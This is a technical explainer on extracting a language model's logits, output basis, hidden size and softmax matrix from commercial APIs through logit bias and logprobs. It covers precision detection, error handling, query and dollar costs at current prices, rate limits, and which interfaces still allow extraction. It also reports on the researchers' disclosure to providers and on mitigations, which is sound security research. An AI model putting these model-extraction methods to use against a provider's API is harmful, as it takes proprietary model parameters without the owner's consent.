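Rounding the logits distorts small differences between them. Logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20, so the two tokens appear equally likely. Logits of 20.06 and 20.07 fall on either side of a rounding boundary and become 20 and 20.125. The difference grows from 0.01 to 0.125, which makes the second token appear 13% more likely than the first.

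These distortions cause no error for a user who measures every token directly, because the API computes its probabilities from the rounded logits. They matter when the user relies on an output basis, because the exact logits lie in a d-dimensional space and the rounded ones lie slightly outside it. Each reading may then be off by up to half a rounding step. Rounding the model's weights does not have this effect, because a rounded softmax matrix still has only d columns. Carlini and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights and found the same hidden size with the same number of queries each time.

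A user can often find out which format the logits have. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) test each format using the unknown term, log D, that all the logprobs in one response share. If the logits are bfloat16 numbers, adding the correct log D to every logprob must give bfloat16 numbers. The format has only 65,536 values, so the first logprob leaves at most that many candidates for log D. The procedure keeps only the candidates that also turn each of the other 19 logprobs into a bfloat16 number. If any candidate remains, the format fits. The procedure tries 8-bit formats, then 16-bit ones, and concludes that the logits are 32-bit if none of them fits.

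The project page, *precision extraction*, gives an example in which log D is 3.137399:

| Returned logprob | Logprob plus log D |
|---|---|
| −1.012399 | 2.125 |
| −2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| −2.828806 | 0.308594 |
| −4.059275 | −0.921875 |

All four sums are bfloat16 numbers, apart from an error of 0.0000002 in the last one. The test allows errors of up to 0.00001 because the server's subtraction is slightly inexact.

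Using 100 prompts per model, Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16. They could not verify this with the providers. A 32-bit result is weaker evidence than a bfloat16 result, because bfloat16's coarser pattern disappears if the server applies any 32-bit arithmetic to the logits before softmax, such as a penalty for repeated words. The test can also confuse similar formats. In a simulation, it misidentified one 8-bit format as another in 11% of cases.

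Sometimes the pattern is visible without any calculation. In the thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the logprobs 0, −19.875, −21.5 and −23.375, apparently from GPT-4.1. All are multiples of an eighth. The top token had nearly all the probability, so log D almost equalled its logit, and each logprob was effectively the difference between that token's logit and the top token's.

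A user who knows the format can also add log D to the recovered logprobs and round each result to the nearest permitted value. This removes any measurement error smaller than half the gap between permitted values, but nothing can restore the precision the model lost in its own rounding.

The precision in which the server adds the bias also affects recovery. The three open servers that Chen and Gong tested, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, all add it in 32-bit arithmetic, two of them with 16-bit weights. If a service added it in bfloat16 instead, a bias of 100 would cause a typical logit to be rounded to the nearest 0.5. Using the smallest bias that brings the token into the list would then limit the rounding error.

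### The same query gets different answers

Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. A server can change that order depending on how many requests it processes together. Chen and Gong ran two small Pythia models with batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8 requests. The logits were identical to the last bit within each batch size but differed by up to five steps of the 32-bit format between batch sizes. Recovery succeeded for all 16 inputs at batch sizes 1 and 4. For 15 of them, the recovered logits differed between the two sizes, though each set was correct for its own batch size.

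A difference of a few 32-bit rounding steps hardly matters unless the server then rounds the logits to bfloat16, when it can push a logit across a rounding boundary and change it by 0.125. A user who combines readings from both versions of the logits gets a distribution that the model never produced.

Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's API varied in this way and treated it as a service with n fixed versions of each output, one of which answers each query at random. Their remedy is to leave the two most likely tokens, r and s, without a bias and to raise only k − 2 others. The biased and unbiased logprobs then satisfy

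$$y_r - y_s = \log p_r - \log p_s$$

The difference between the logprobs of the top two tokens therefore stays the same however the user changes the other tokens' logits, so the user can use it to identify which version replied. Suppose two servers run the toy model, and the logit of "midnight" is 2 below that of "time" on the first and 1.99 below on the second. With k = 3, a query that raises "of" returns the logprobs of all three tokens. If those of "time" and "midnight" differ by 2, the user records the value for "of" as coming from the first server.

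Covering the vocabulary takes v/(k − 2) batches of tokens. If the n versions are equally common, the chosen one answers each batch after n attempts on average, so a full output takes about nv/(k − 2) calls. For v = 100,000, k = 5 and n = 4, that is about 133,000 calls, compared with 25,000 for an API that doesn't vary. If one version answers half of all queries, the user should collect that one, because it takes only two attempts per batch on average, however many other versions there are.

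Different columns of an output basis can come from different versions of the model, because the versions share a softmax matrix and so their outputs lie in the same d-dimensional space, apart from rounding. But all the values within a column must come from one version, because a mixed column usually lies outside that space.

The remedy fails in several situations:

- If the provider adds fresh random noise to every response, no two responses share a version, so there is nothing to sort. The user can only average. The error falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many calls.
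- Two versions may have the same difference between their top tokens but differ elsewhere. This is more likely when the logits are bfloat16 or the API rounds its logprobs, because the difference can then take fewer values.
- The list must contain at least three tokens. With k = 2, the two unbiased tokens fill it.

When an API returns only the chosen token, a single wrong response ruins a binary search for the gap between two tokens' logits. The search discards the half of the interval that contains the true gap, and later responses only narrow the wrong half. The user can detect this error by repeating the queries at both ends of the final interval.

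A better approach is to repeat each comparison during the search. Chen and Gong simulated this for recovering two exact logits, giving each response a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Rule for each comparison | Correct recoveries out of 2,520 | Average number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 17 | 48 |
| Take the majority of nine | 2,411 | 437 |
| Repeat until one answer is far more probable | 2,502 | 243 |
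| Repeat until a confidence interval excludes one half | 2,520 | 2,944 |

Asking once almost always fails because all 48 responses must be right, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. The third rule beats the majority vote on both measures because it uses few repeats on clear comparisons and more on doubtful ones. However, it requires the user to know an upper limit on the error rate, which the last rule does not. The simulation kept the logits fixed and varied only the responses, so it doesn't cover a service whose logits change.

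### Nearly redundant tokens

A user who reconstructs an output from a basis can get large errors by reading the wrong tokens, even when the readings are good. For example, suppose a basis has two outputs and three tokens, and the true coefficients of a new output are −2 and −3. The user reads tokens A and B and calculates C, but the reading for B is off by 0.001.

| Token | Basis output 1 | Basis output 2 | True log-ratio | User's value |
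|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 (reading) |
| B | 1 | 0.001 | −2.003 | −2.002 (reading) |
| C | 1 | 2 | −8 | −6 (calculation) |

The reading for A gives $x_1 = -2$. Subtracting it from the reading for B leaves $0.001\,x_2 = -0.002$, so $x_2 = -2$ instead of −3. An error of 0.001 in the reading causes an error of 1 in the coefficient, and the calculated probability of C is e² (about 7.4) times too high. The system is ill-conditioned because its two rows, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), point in almost the same direction. The readings therefore contain almost no information about $x_2$.

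One remedy is to read more tokens than there are coefficients. No coefficients will then match all the readings exactly, so the user chooses those that minimise the sum of the squared differences (a least-squares fit). If the user also reads C, the fit gives −1.9995 and −3.00025, and the errors are smaller than the original error in the reading.

Engineers have the same problem when they reconstruct a physical field, such as a flow, from measurements at a few points. *Stability of discrete empirical interpolation and gappy proper orthogonal decomposition* (2018) shows that noise can grow when there are exactly as many measurements as basis vectors. Taking more measurements at random points and fitting them by regression avoids this with high probability.

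Suppose the rows of the basis behaved like random vectors. If the user read m tokens, the typical error in a calculated log-ratio would then be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m - d - 1}}$$

times the error in the readings. For d = 4,096, this factor is 6.4 with 100 extra tokens, 2.1 with m = 5,000 and 1.0 with m = 8,192. For logits between 16 and 32, bfloat16 rounding produces a typical error of 0.036, so with 100 extra tokens the calculated probabilities would be off by about 25%. Real rows are not random vectors, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest reading at least several hundred extra tokens.

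The other remedy is to choose the tokens well. *Data-Driven Sparse Sensor Placement for Reconstruction* (2017) uses a standard algorithm called QR factorisation with pivoting, which works on the rows of the basis:

1. Choose the token whose row is longest.
2. From every other row, subtract the part that points in the same direction as the chosen one.
3. Choose the token with the longest remaining row, and repeat until there are d tokens.

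In the example, the algorithm chooses C first because (1, 2) is the longest row. After the subtraction, the remaining length is 0.8944 for A and 0.8940 for B, so it chooses A next. The user then calculates $x_2$ as half the difference between the two readings, and an error of 0.001 in either reading changes $x_2$ by only 0.0005.

The remedies work best together. In a test with 40 basis vectors, reading 80 points chosen by pivoted QR gave a quarter of the error of an older selection method that read 40. *A Training Set Subsampling Strategy for the Reduced Basis Method* (2021) describes another way to choose the extra points, which is to add whichever one most reduces the maximum amount the fit can magnify an error. The choice of tokens depends only on the basis, so the user makes it once and reads the same tokens for every prompt.

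### A basis that is out of date

A provider may update the model after the user has collected a basis. The user can detect this cheaply by sending the same prompt regularly and watching for changes in the logprobs. Single responses vary, so *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares each token's average logprob over repeated requests, each for a single output token. But the averages can also shift after changes that leave the basis valid, such as new hidden instructions or new hardware. To check the basis itself, the user must test whether new outputs still lie in the space it spans.

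Finlayson and colleagues list what a user can infer from the two observations together. The last column adds what each case means for the basis.

| Logprobs on a fixed prompt | Space of outputs | Likely change | Old basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | None | Valid |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or retraining that left the softmax matrix alone | Valid |
| Different | Different in a few dimensions | Low-rank update | Repairable |
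| Different | Different | Full retraining | Needs replacing |

A low-rank update (LoRA) retrains a model with little compute. It adds the product of two thin matrices, with a small inner dimension q, to a weight matrix. If the provider applies one to the softmax matrix, every new output is the sum of a vector in the old space and a correction that lies in at most q dimensions. The user can therefore keep the old basis and add about q new full outputs. With q = 16, that means collecting 16 new outputs instead of 4,096, and each reconstruction needs 16 more readings. This repair follows from the algebra, but Finlayson and colleagues discuss only how to detect such updates and leave an efficient detection algorithm to later work.

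The residual is the difference between an output and its best fit in a basis. It is sensitive to even a little retraining. When Finlayson and colleagues matched an output to the training checkpoint that produced it, the bases from neighbouring checkpoints left large residuals.

### Checking the result

Four checks catch most of these failures. Before running them, the user should estimate the normal error of a single reading, because the later checks use it as a baseline.

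The total probability is the cheapest check, since it needs no new queries. Softmax makes any set of logits add up to 1, so the user has to use the top token's own probability from the unbiased query instead:

$$p_r \sum_{i=1}^{v} e^{z_i - z_r} = 1$$

If a user of the toy model recorded "midnight" as 1 below "time" instead of 2, the probabilities would add up to 1.19. The check detects errors in likely tokens, missing likely tokens and mistakes in the formula, such as a bias with the wrong sign. It cannot detect errors in rare tokens, because making a one-in-a-million token ten times too likely would raise the total by only 0.000009. The check is also impossible if the API returns no logprobs, and it reveals little when the top token has almost all the probability.

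To measure how much the answers vary, the user sends a random sample of the queries again, preferably at a different time of day, and calculates the spread. This detects random noise, multiple versions, wrong steps in a binary search and updates during collection. It cannot detect an error that is the same every time, such as rounding or noise that the provider fixes for each prompt, so some of the repeats should use a different bias. In the toy model, biases of 8 and 10 on "of" must both give a difference of −7. If the results disagree, the service may be adding the bias at low precision or applying an undisclosed limit to it.

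Chen and Gong found that a recovered answer can be wrong even when it is consistent with every response collected so far. This happened with seven answers in one of their tests, and only additional queries designed for a different range of logits revealed the errors.

To test a reconstruction, the user reads a few hundred tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary, leaves them out of the fit and compares the calculated values with the readings. Large errors can come from an outdated basis, nearly redundant tokens, a basis with too few outputs or readings from different model versions, and the check doesn't show which. It can also miss errors that affect only a few tokens. If 1% of the calculated values are wrong, 300 held-out tokens will include at least one of them 95% of the time, but the check will almost certainly miss an error in a single token. A user who cares about particular tokens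 should read those directly.

The least-squares residual also needs no new queries, as long as the user read more tokens than there are coefficients. With exactly d readings, the fit always matches them perfectly, even when the answer is badly wrong, as in the example with tokens A and B. With m readings, the fit absorbs part of the error, and the typical residual is only

$$\sqrt{1 - d/m}$$

times the typical error of a reading. For d = 4,096 and m = 5,000, the factor is 0.43. A user who expects errors of 0.036 should therefore expect residuals of about 0.015, and should treat residuals of 0.036 as a sign that the basis is out of date or that the readings come from mixed versions. A small residual doesn't rule out nearly redundant tokens, because the wrong coefficients can match the readings as well as the right ones. Nor can it reveal a change in the hidden prompt or identify the version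 that answered, since all of those outputs lie in the same space.

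## What recovery costs in queries and money

Every call to a commercial API counts towards a request limit, and every token in the prompt and the response costs money. Recovery uses calls, billed tokens and time, and reducing one may do little to reduce the others.

### Tokens per logit

Suppose a prompt has t tokens, the service adds Δ tokens of overhead to every call, and the model generates m tokens. The call then uses t + Δ + m tokens. The reference-token method recovers k − 1 logits at each generated position, so the number of tokens per logit is

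$$\frac{t + \Delta + m}{m(k-1)}$$

With k = 5, one prompt token, one response token and Δ overhead tokens per query, recovery takes (2 + Δ)/4 tokens per vocabulary entry. This is 0.5 without overhead and 2.25 with the seven overhead tokens that Carlini and colleagues counted for gpt-3.5-turbo. With that overhead, recovering the full distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 225,000 tokens.

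Long prompts add many more tokens than the overhead does, because the user has to resend the whole prompt with every call. A 500-token prompt needs 508/4 = 127 tokens per logit, or 12.7 million tokens for a full output. The user should therefore collect an output basis with very short prompts, but can't shorten the prompts whose distributions they want.

The price also depends on the mix of prompt and generated tokens. In late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, generated tokens cost five times as much as prompt tokens for all of its newest models, so longer responses reduce the price less than they reduce the number of tokens. Generating 20 tokens per call instead of one reduces the number of calls by a factor of 20 and the tokens per logit by a factor of 6.4, but the cost per logit by a factor of only 2.4. A one-token call costs as much as 13 prompt tokens and recovers four logits,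 while a 20-token call costs as much as 108 prompt tokens and recovers 80 logits.

### The 2024 estimates, recalculated

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of each method for an API like that of gpt-3.5-turbo, with v = 100,000, d = 4,096 and k = 5. Their prices for a basis all imply a price of $5 per million calls. For example, the reference-token method needs 4,096 outputs of 25,000 calls each, or 102.4 million calls, which they priced at $512. The table uses the per-call price to work out the cost of a single output and corrects one of the published rows.

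| Method | Calls per output | Cost per output | Cost of a basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| k tokens per query | 20,000 | $0.10 | $410 |
| Reference token | 25,000 | $0.13 | $512 |
| Reference token, API with four versions of each output | 133,000 | $0.67 | $2,724 |
| Binary search, as published | 800,000 | $4.00 | $16,384 |
| Binary search, corrected | 2.66 million | $13.29 | about $54,000 |
| Any further output, once the user has a basis | about 800 | $0.004 | – |

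The binary-search row is wrong because it uses a base-10 logarithm instead of base 2. Finlayson and colleagues give the number of calls as v log(B/ε), with a maximum bias B of 100 and a tolerance ε of one in a million. The ratio B/ε is 100 million, and its base-10 logarithm, 8, produces their figure of 800,000 calls. But each response halves the interval, so the logarithm should be base 2, which gives 26.6. A full output therefore takes about 2.66 million calls, and a basis costs about $54,000. Rounding up to 27 whole queries per token raises these figures to 2.7 million calls and $55,300.

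For a user who sees only the chosen token, putting balanced biases on many tokens is cheaper than binary search. This method takes 3.7 queries per logit, so a full output takes 370,000 calls and a basis costs about $7,600. That is less than half of even the uncorrected figure, but the precision is slightly lower.

With the reference-token method, the last row becomes 1,024 calls and half a cent.

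Finlayson and colleagues say in their abstract that a user can learn a surprising amount about gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. That is enough to find a basis if the API always gives the same answer to the same query, but they found that OpenAI's API did not, and the method that allows for four versions costs $2,724. Finding only the hidden size is much cheaper, since reading 5,000 tokens in each of 5,000 outputs takes 6.25 million calls, or about $31. With four versions, it takes 33 million calls, or about $167.

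### When a basis pays for itself

Suppose a user wants N full outputs. Measuring every token in all of them takes Nv/(k − 1) calls. With a basis, the first d outputs take just as many calls as before, and each later one takes d/(k − 1). The number of calls saved is

$$\frac{(N-d)(v-d)}{k-1}$$

The saving in calls is zero when N = d, because the user has only just finished collecting the basis. A user who needs fewer than d outputs should measure them directly. In the 2024 example, each output after the 4,096th saves 23,976 calls.

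| Outputs wanted | Calls without a basis | Calls with a basis | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 102 million | 102 million | none |
| 10,000 | 250 million | 108 million | 2.3 times |
| 100,000 | 2.5 billion | 201 million | 12.5 times |
| 1,000,000 | 25 billion | 1.12 billion | 22.3 times |

For 100,000 outputs, the basis takes 102.4 million calls and the remaining 95,904 outputs take 98.2 million. At $5 per million calls, the total is about $1,000 instead of $12,500. Reading 5,000 tokens per output instead of 4,096, to reduce errors, would raise the total from 201 million calls to 222 million.

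As N grows, the reduction approaches v/d, which is 24.4 here. It reaches half of this limit when N equals v − d, and 90% when N is nine times that, or about 863,000 outputs. Few individual users need that many outputs, but Finlayson and colleagues point out that any number of users can share one basis. A user who receives a basis from someone else saves calls from the first output.

The break-even point of d outputs assumes that every call costs the same and recovers the same number of logits. In two common situations, it takes fewer outputs to break even.

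If the prompts of interest are long, say 500 tokens each, a call on one of them uses 508 tokens, compared with nine for a call on a one-token basis prompt. Collecting the basis takes 922 million tokens but then saves 12.2 million on each output, so it reduces total token use from the 76th output onward.

The user can also collect the basis by reading many positions per call, because the texts don't matter. With 20 positions per call, the basis takes 5.1 million calls instead of 102.4 million, and it starts to save calls after 214 outputs. It starts to save money only after about 1,800 outputs, because the long responses consist mostly of generated tokens, which are assumed to be five times the price of prompt tokens. Both figures assume one-token prompts throughout.

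### What recovery cost on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues provide the best evidence of what recovery costs in practice. They found the hidden sizes of five OpenAI models and, for two of these, also recovered the softmax matrix as far as outputs can determine it. Recovering the matrix takes the same data as recovering an output basis, so the two cost the same.

| Model | Finding the hidden size | Recovering the matrix | Basis for the matrix cost |
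|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 | measured |
| babbage | $2 | $12 | measured |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 | estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 | estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 | estimated |

The researchers didn't try to recover the last three matrices, to protect the models' weights, and instead extrapolated the cost from each model's size. Recovering a complete basis was cheap for small models, at $16 in total for ada and babbage. The figures for gpt-3.5-turbo are less certain because nobody has published the cost of a complete recovery at that scale.

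Carlini and colleagues' estimate of $2,000 is about four times the $512 that Finlayson and colleagues calculated for a similar model. The difference comes from the number of queries, since both estimates work out to about $0.000005 per query. Carlini and colleagues expected to need fewer than 400 million queries, while Finlayson and colleagues estimated 102 million. Part of the gap may be rounding, because 400 million is a rounded upper limit.

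The chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, costs four times as much for the same query limit. The overhead tokens may account for some of the difference, and prices per token also differ between models.

Recovery on this scale also takes time. OpenAI later allowed its highest-paying customers 10,000 requests a minute to babbage-002. Carlini and colleagues estimate that finding the model's hidden size takes at most four million queries, which would take less than seven hours at that rate. If the same rate applied to gpt-3.5-turbo, 400 million queries would take four weeks.

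### A hypothetical model at late-2026 prices

Newer models have larger vocabularies, and OpenAI's API now returns up to 20 logprobs instead of five. The calculations below show how these changes would affect the cost of recovery for a hypothetical model with v = 200,000, d = 8,192 and k = 20. They assume that the API adds the bias before it computes the logprobs it returns, which a provider may not allow. They also assume one-token prompts and the seven overhead tokens of gpt-3.5-turbo.

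The reference-token method reads 19 new tokens per call, so a full output takes 200,000/19 calls, or 10,527 rounded up. Finding the basis takes 8,192 times as many calls, about 86.2 million. Once the user has the basis, each further output takes 432 calls. The basis takes fewer calls than in the 2024 example, even though the vocabulary and hidden size are both about twice as large, because each call reads almost five times as many tokens.

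Each call has eight input tokens and one output token. The next table shows the cost at the prices of four OpenAI models, which are only examples of what providers charge. The GPT-6.2 prices come from OpenAI's late-2026 price list, and the GPT-6 Luna prices are those OpenAI charged in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the price for that model is promotional.

| Price level | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One full output | Basis | Further output with the basis |
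|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.09 | $8,970 | $0.045 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.55 | $4,480 | $0.022 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.27 | $2,240 | $0.011 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.014 | $112 | $0.0006 |

At the top price, a call costs 8 × $0.000008 for the input plus $0.00004 for the output, or $0.000104. A call at the lowest price costs 1/80 as much, so the choice of model affects the cost more than the choice between most methods that use logprobs.

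OpenAI's Batch API halves the price of requests submitted in bulk for later processing. The reference-token method suits batches because the user knows the reference token after one unbiased query per prompt and can then write all the other queries in advance. With the discount, the basis would cost about $4,480 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Binary search benefits less because each query depends on the previous answer, so the user would have to submit about 27 batches in succession.

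If each call reads 20 positions, finding the basis takes only 4.3 million calls. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, those calls would cost about $3,730, or $1,860 if sent in batches.

Many recent models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and users may have to pay for it at the output price, which could make all these figures far too low. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's lowest reasoning setting is "low", whereas users can switch reasoning off in GPT-5.6 Sol. If every call at GPT-6.2 Astra's price included 100 billed reasoning tokens, the basis would cost about $354,000 instead of $8,970. The results might also be useless, because the first visible token would depend on the hidden text as well as the prompt, and the hidden text could differ between calls.

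Long prompts are expensive too, but caching can reduce the cost. With a 2,000-token prompt, measuring every token at GPT-6.2 Astra's price would cost about $169, and using a basis would cost about $7. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for input that it has stored from an earlier request. If it stored the whole prompt, these costs would fall to about $9.40 and $0.39, plus two cents for storing the prompt for 30 minutes.

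### How long it would take

OpenAI limits requests and tokens separately, and a user has to stay within both. For GPT-6 Astra, the limits rise from 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute in the lowest paid tier to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute in the highest. The table applies these limits to the hypothetical model.

| Task | Calls | At 500 requests a minute | At 15,000 requests a minute |
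|---|---|---|---|
| One full output | 10,527 | 21 minutes | 42 seconds |
| Basis, one position per call | 86.2 million | 120 days | 4 days |
| Basis, 20 positions per call | 4.3 million | 6 days | 4.8 hours |
| Further output with the basis | 432 | 52 seconds | 2 seconds |

With short prompts, a user reaches the request limit before the token limit. At 15,000 nine-token calls a minute, the user consumes 135,000 tokens, about 0.3% of the 40 million allowed. Reading several positions per call is therefore more useful for saving time than for saving money. The user reaches the token limit first only when each call uses more than 2,667 tokens (40 million divided by 15,000).

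If an endpoint accepts a list of prompts, one request can also contain many basis prompts, with the same 19 tokens raised for all of them. OpenAI's *Rate limits* recommends combining tasks this way when a user has reached the request limit but not the token limit.

Several other rules affect a long recovery:

- Failed requests count towards the limit, so immediately repeating them only slows the job down.
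- The limits apply to the whole organisation, so dividing the work among colleagues doesn't help.
- Monthly spending has a limit of its own. It is $5,000 in the second-highest tier and $200,000 in the highest, which a customer reaches after paying $1,000. The basis at GPT-6.2 Astra's price would exceed the lower of these limits at the standard rate but not in batches.
- Above a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises customers to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. One-token prompts stay far below this level, but 2,000-token prompts at full speed would reach 30 million, and the user would need more than two hours to build up to it.

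The Batch API limits how many input tokens can be queued, rather than how many requests can be sent per minute. The highest tier allows 15 billion queued tokens. The queries for the whole basis need about 690 million, so they can all be queued at once. The elapsed time then depends on how quickly OpenAI processes them.

If the API returned only the chosen token, time would be a greater obstacle than money for a cheap model. At 3.7 queries per logit, recovering the basis would take about 6.1 billion calls, which would cost around $630,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price but only $7,900 at GPT-6 Luna's. At 15,000 requests a minute, the calls would take 281 days, and the provider could easily change the model before the user had finished.

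Finlayson and colleagues warn providers against relying on this inefficiency, because one person can collect a basis and publish it. Anyone who has the basis needs about 30,300 calls to recover another output of the hypothetical model, which would cost $3.15 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. The request limit would allow that many calls in two minutes, but each batch of 300 tokens needs about 1,100 queries made one after another. At one second per response, recovering the full distribution would take just under 20 minutes.

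## Which interfaces permit recovery now

The methods that need the fewest queries require an API that returns several logprobs and computes them after adding the user's logit bias. OpenAI had such an API until early 2024. As of late 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google appears to offer one. Users of some OpenAI models may still be able to search by adjusting the bias and observing which token the model chooses. People who run open-weight models themselves can get every logprob directly.

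### The disclosure and the changes that followed

Carlini and colleagues found that their method worked on the APIs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Before publishing, they told every provider they knew to be vulnerable and several others whose APIs a variant of the method might affect. They tested OpenAI's models with its permission. After OpenAI confirmed the results, they deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper came out.

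The paper does not describe what each company changed, so the clearest account of OpenAI's change comes from its users. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user explains that the API now returns logprobs computed without the bias because of the paper. Another post discusses a response in which the bias changed the chosen token to "B", when "The" or "Option" would otherwise have been more likely, but did not change the logprobs.

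The change probably came between mid-February and late March 2024. Finlayson and colleagues were still collecting outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo on 19 February, using a method that needs logprobs that reflect logit bias. A thread called "Logit_bias does not work now", listed as related under *Why won't I see the effects of logit bias in logprobs?*, was last active on 24 March.

The change blocks the reference-token method, but a search based on the chosen token still works because the bias still affects which token the model produces. Even the best search takes about 70 times as many queries as the reference-token method would with 20 logprobs.

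OpenAI also documents that the API reports a logprob of −9999.0 when the generated token is outside the 20 most likely. This stops a user from forcing such a token with a large bias and reading its raw logprob.

### What the interfaces offer in late 2026

| Interface | Date of evidence | Logprobs returned | Logit bias | Logprobs include the bias? | Best remaining route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
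| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | October 2026 | up to 20 | −100 to 100; no token limit stated | undocumented; users of earlier models say no | search on the chosen token, if the model accepts a bias |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | October 2026 | none | undocumented for these models | does not apply | none reliable |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | 2026 | yes; LangChain gives a maximum of 20 | none listed | does not apply | sampling |
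| Google: Gemini 3.x | 2026 | none, according to a forum reply | none listed | does not apply | sampling |
| vLLM, for open-weight models | undated | 20 by default; the operator can allow all v | yes | the operator decides | reading every logprob |
| Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek | – | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |

OpenAI's reference page says that the API adds the bias before sampling, but this doesn't establish whether the returned logprobs include it. A user can find out with two queries. In the toy model, a bias of 1 on "midnight" raises its logprob from −2.186 to −1.362 if the API includes the bias, and leaves it at −2.186 if not. The page no longer states the 300-token limit on biases that applied when Carlini and colleagues did their work.

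Reasoning models are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs and temperature from any request that uses reasoning. Users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the last two return no logprobs. The guide does not list logit bias among the settings to remove. Even if Astra accepts a bias, a search would be unreliable, because the user cannot set the temperature to zero and each response follows its own hidden reasoning. The guide does not cover the GPT-6.2 models.

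The service doesn't always match the documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per position, the most they requested. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one but gave a server error when asked for two or more. According to a later post, requesting 20 logprobs worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias and a temperature but did not return logprobs, which left the search as the only recovery method. OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down in July 2026.

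Some users have doubted that the logit bias works. A forum thread last active in January 2025 is titled "API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all". But in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, from about three months later, banning two tokens for "Engine" changed gpt-4o-mini's title from "Whispers of the Engine Guru" to "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard", so bans worked on that model. A search also needs positive biases of exact sizes. An OpenAI help page still described both positive and negative biases in July 2026. A user can test any model by adding a bias of 100 to an unlikely token and checking whether it appears.

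Google offered a logit bias when Carlini and colleagues began their work, but Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig*, the list of settings for Vertex AI, had none in March 2026. The list includes settings for logprobs, which Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced for Gemini on Vertex AI. According to LangChain, a software library for building on language models, a request can ask for the logprobs of 1 to 20 top tokens. Without a bias, repeating the request returns only the same few tokens. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports receiving logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the newer models, and a reply says that Google has withdrawn them from all 3.x models on purpose.

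With open-weight models, access depends on who runs the server. vLLM returns at most 20 logprobs by default, but the operator can raise the maximum to the whole vocabulary, according to an answer in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* on vLLM's forum. Someone who runs the model can therefore read the full distribution in one query, while a customer of a hosting company has to accept the company's settings. If the server returns logprobs that include the bias, the reference-token method works. If it returns raw logprobs, the customer can search for the logits of about d tokens and calculate the rest from the public softmax matrix. For d = 4,096, that takes about 15,000 queries, even for the first output.

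### What each restriction closes

Carlini and colleagues propose several restrictions, each of which they say would reduce functionality. These restrictions are meant mainly to protect the softmax matrix and the hidden size, and they don't necessarily protect the distribution for a single prompt.

| Restriction | Reference-token method | Search on the chosen token | Output basis | Legitimate use it costs |
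|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the logit bias | closed | closed | closed | banning words and steering text |
| Forbid bias and logprobs in one request | closed | open | open, through search | seeing logprobs for steered text |
| Compute logprobs before the bias | closed | open | open, through search | seeing how a bias changes the probabilities |
| Replace the bias with a block-list | depends on the logprobs | closed | depends on the logprobs | raising tokens and small adjustments |
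| Limit biased queries per prompt | closed for full outputs | closed for full outputs | closed if the limit is low enough | reusing one prompt many times |
| Add noise to the logits | less precise | less reliable | less precise | accurate probabilities |
| Change the output layer | open | open | closed | none directly, but the model costs more |

Removing the logit bias is the simplest and most thorough of these, but it would stop researchers from using the bias to force text into a required form or to imitate fine-tuning by shifting the logits at each step.

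An API could forbid requests that combine a bias with logprobs, much as OpenAI stopped users from combining logprobs with a repeated prompt in 2023. OpenAI's actual solution is to return raw logprobs when a bias is set. The two approaches reveal about the same information, because under a ban a user could still request the top 20 logprobs in one query and send the biased queries separately. OpenAI's solution is more convenient for legitimate users, who can still request both at once.

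A limit on biased queries per prompt works if the user can read fewer than d values per prompt. Each new prompt adds d unknown coefficients, so more prompts never provide enough equations. For d = 4,096, the limit would have to be below about 820 queries with five logprobs per response, or 205 with 20. Carlini and colleagues point out three problems. First, the provider can't derive the limit from d without revealing d. Second, it has to keep a record of everyone's queries. Third, it has to count all customers' queries together because one person can open many accounts, and this raises privacy concerns. Many customers also send identical short prompts, so they could use up each other's allowance.

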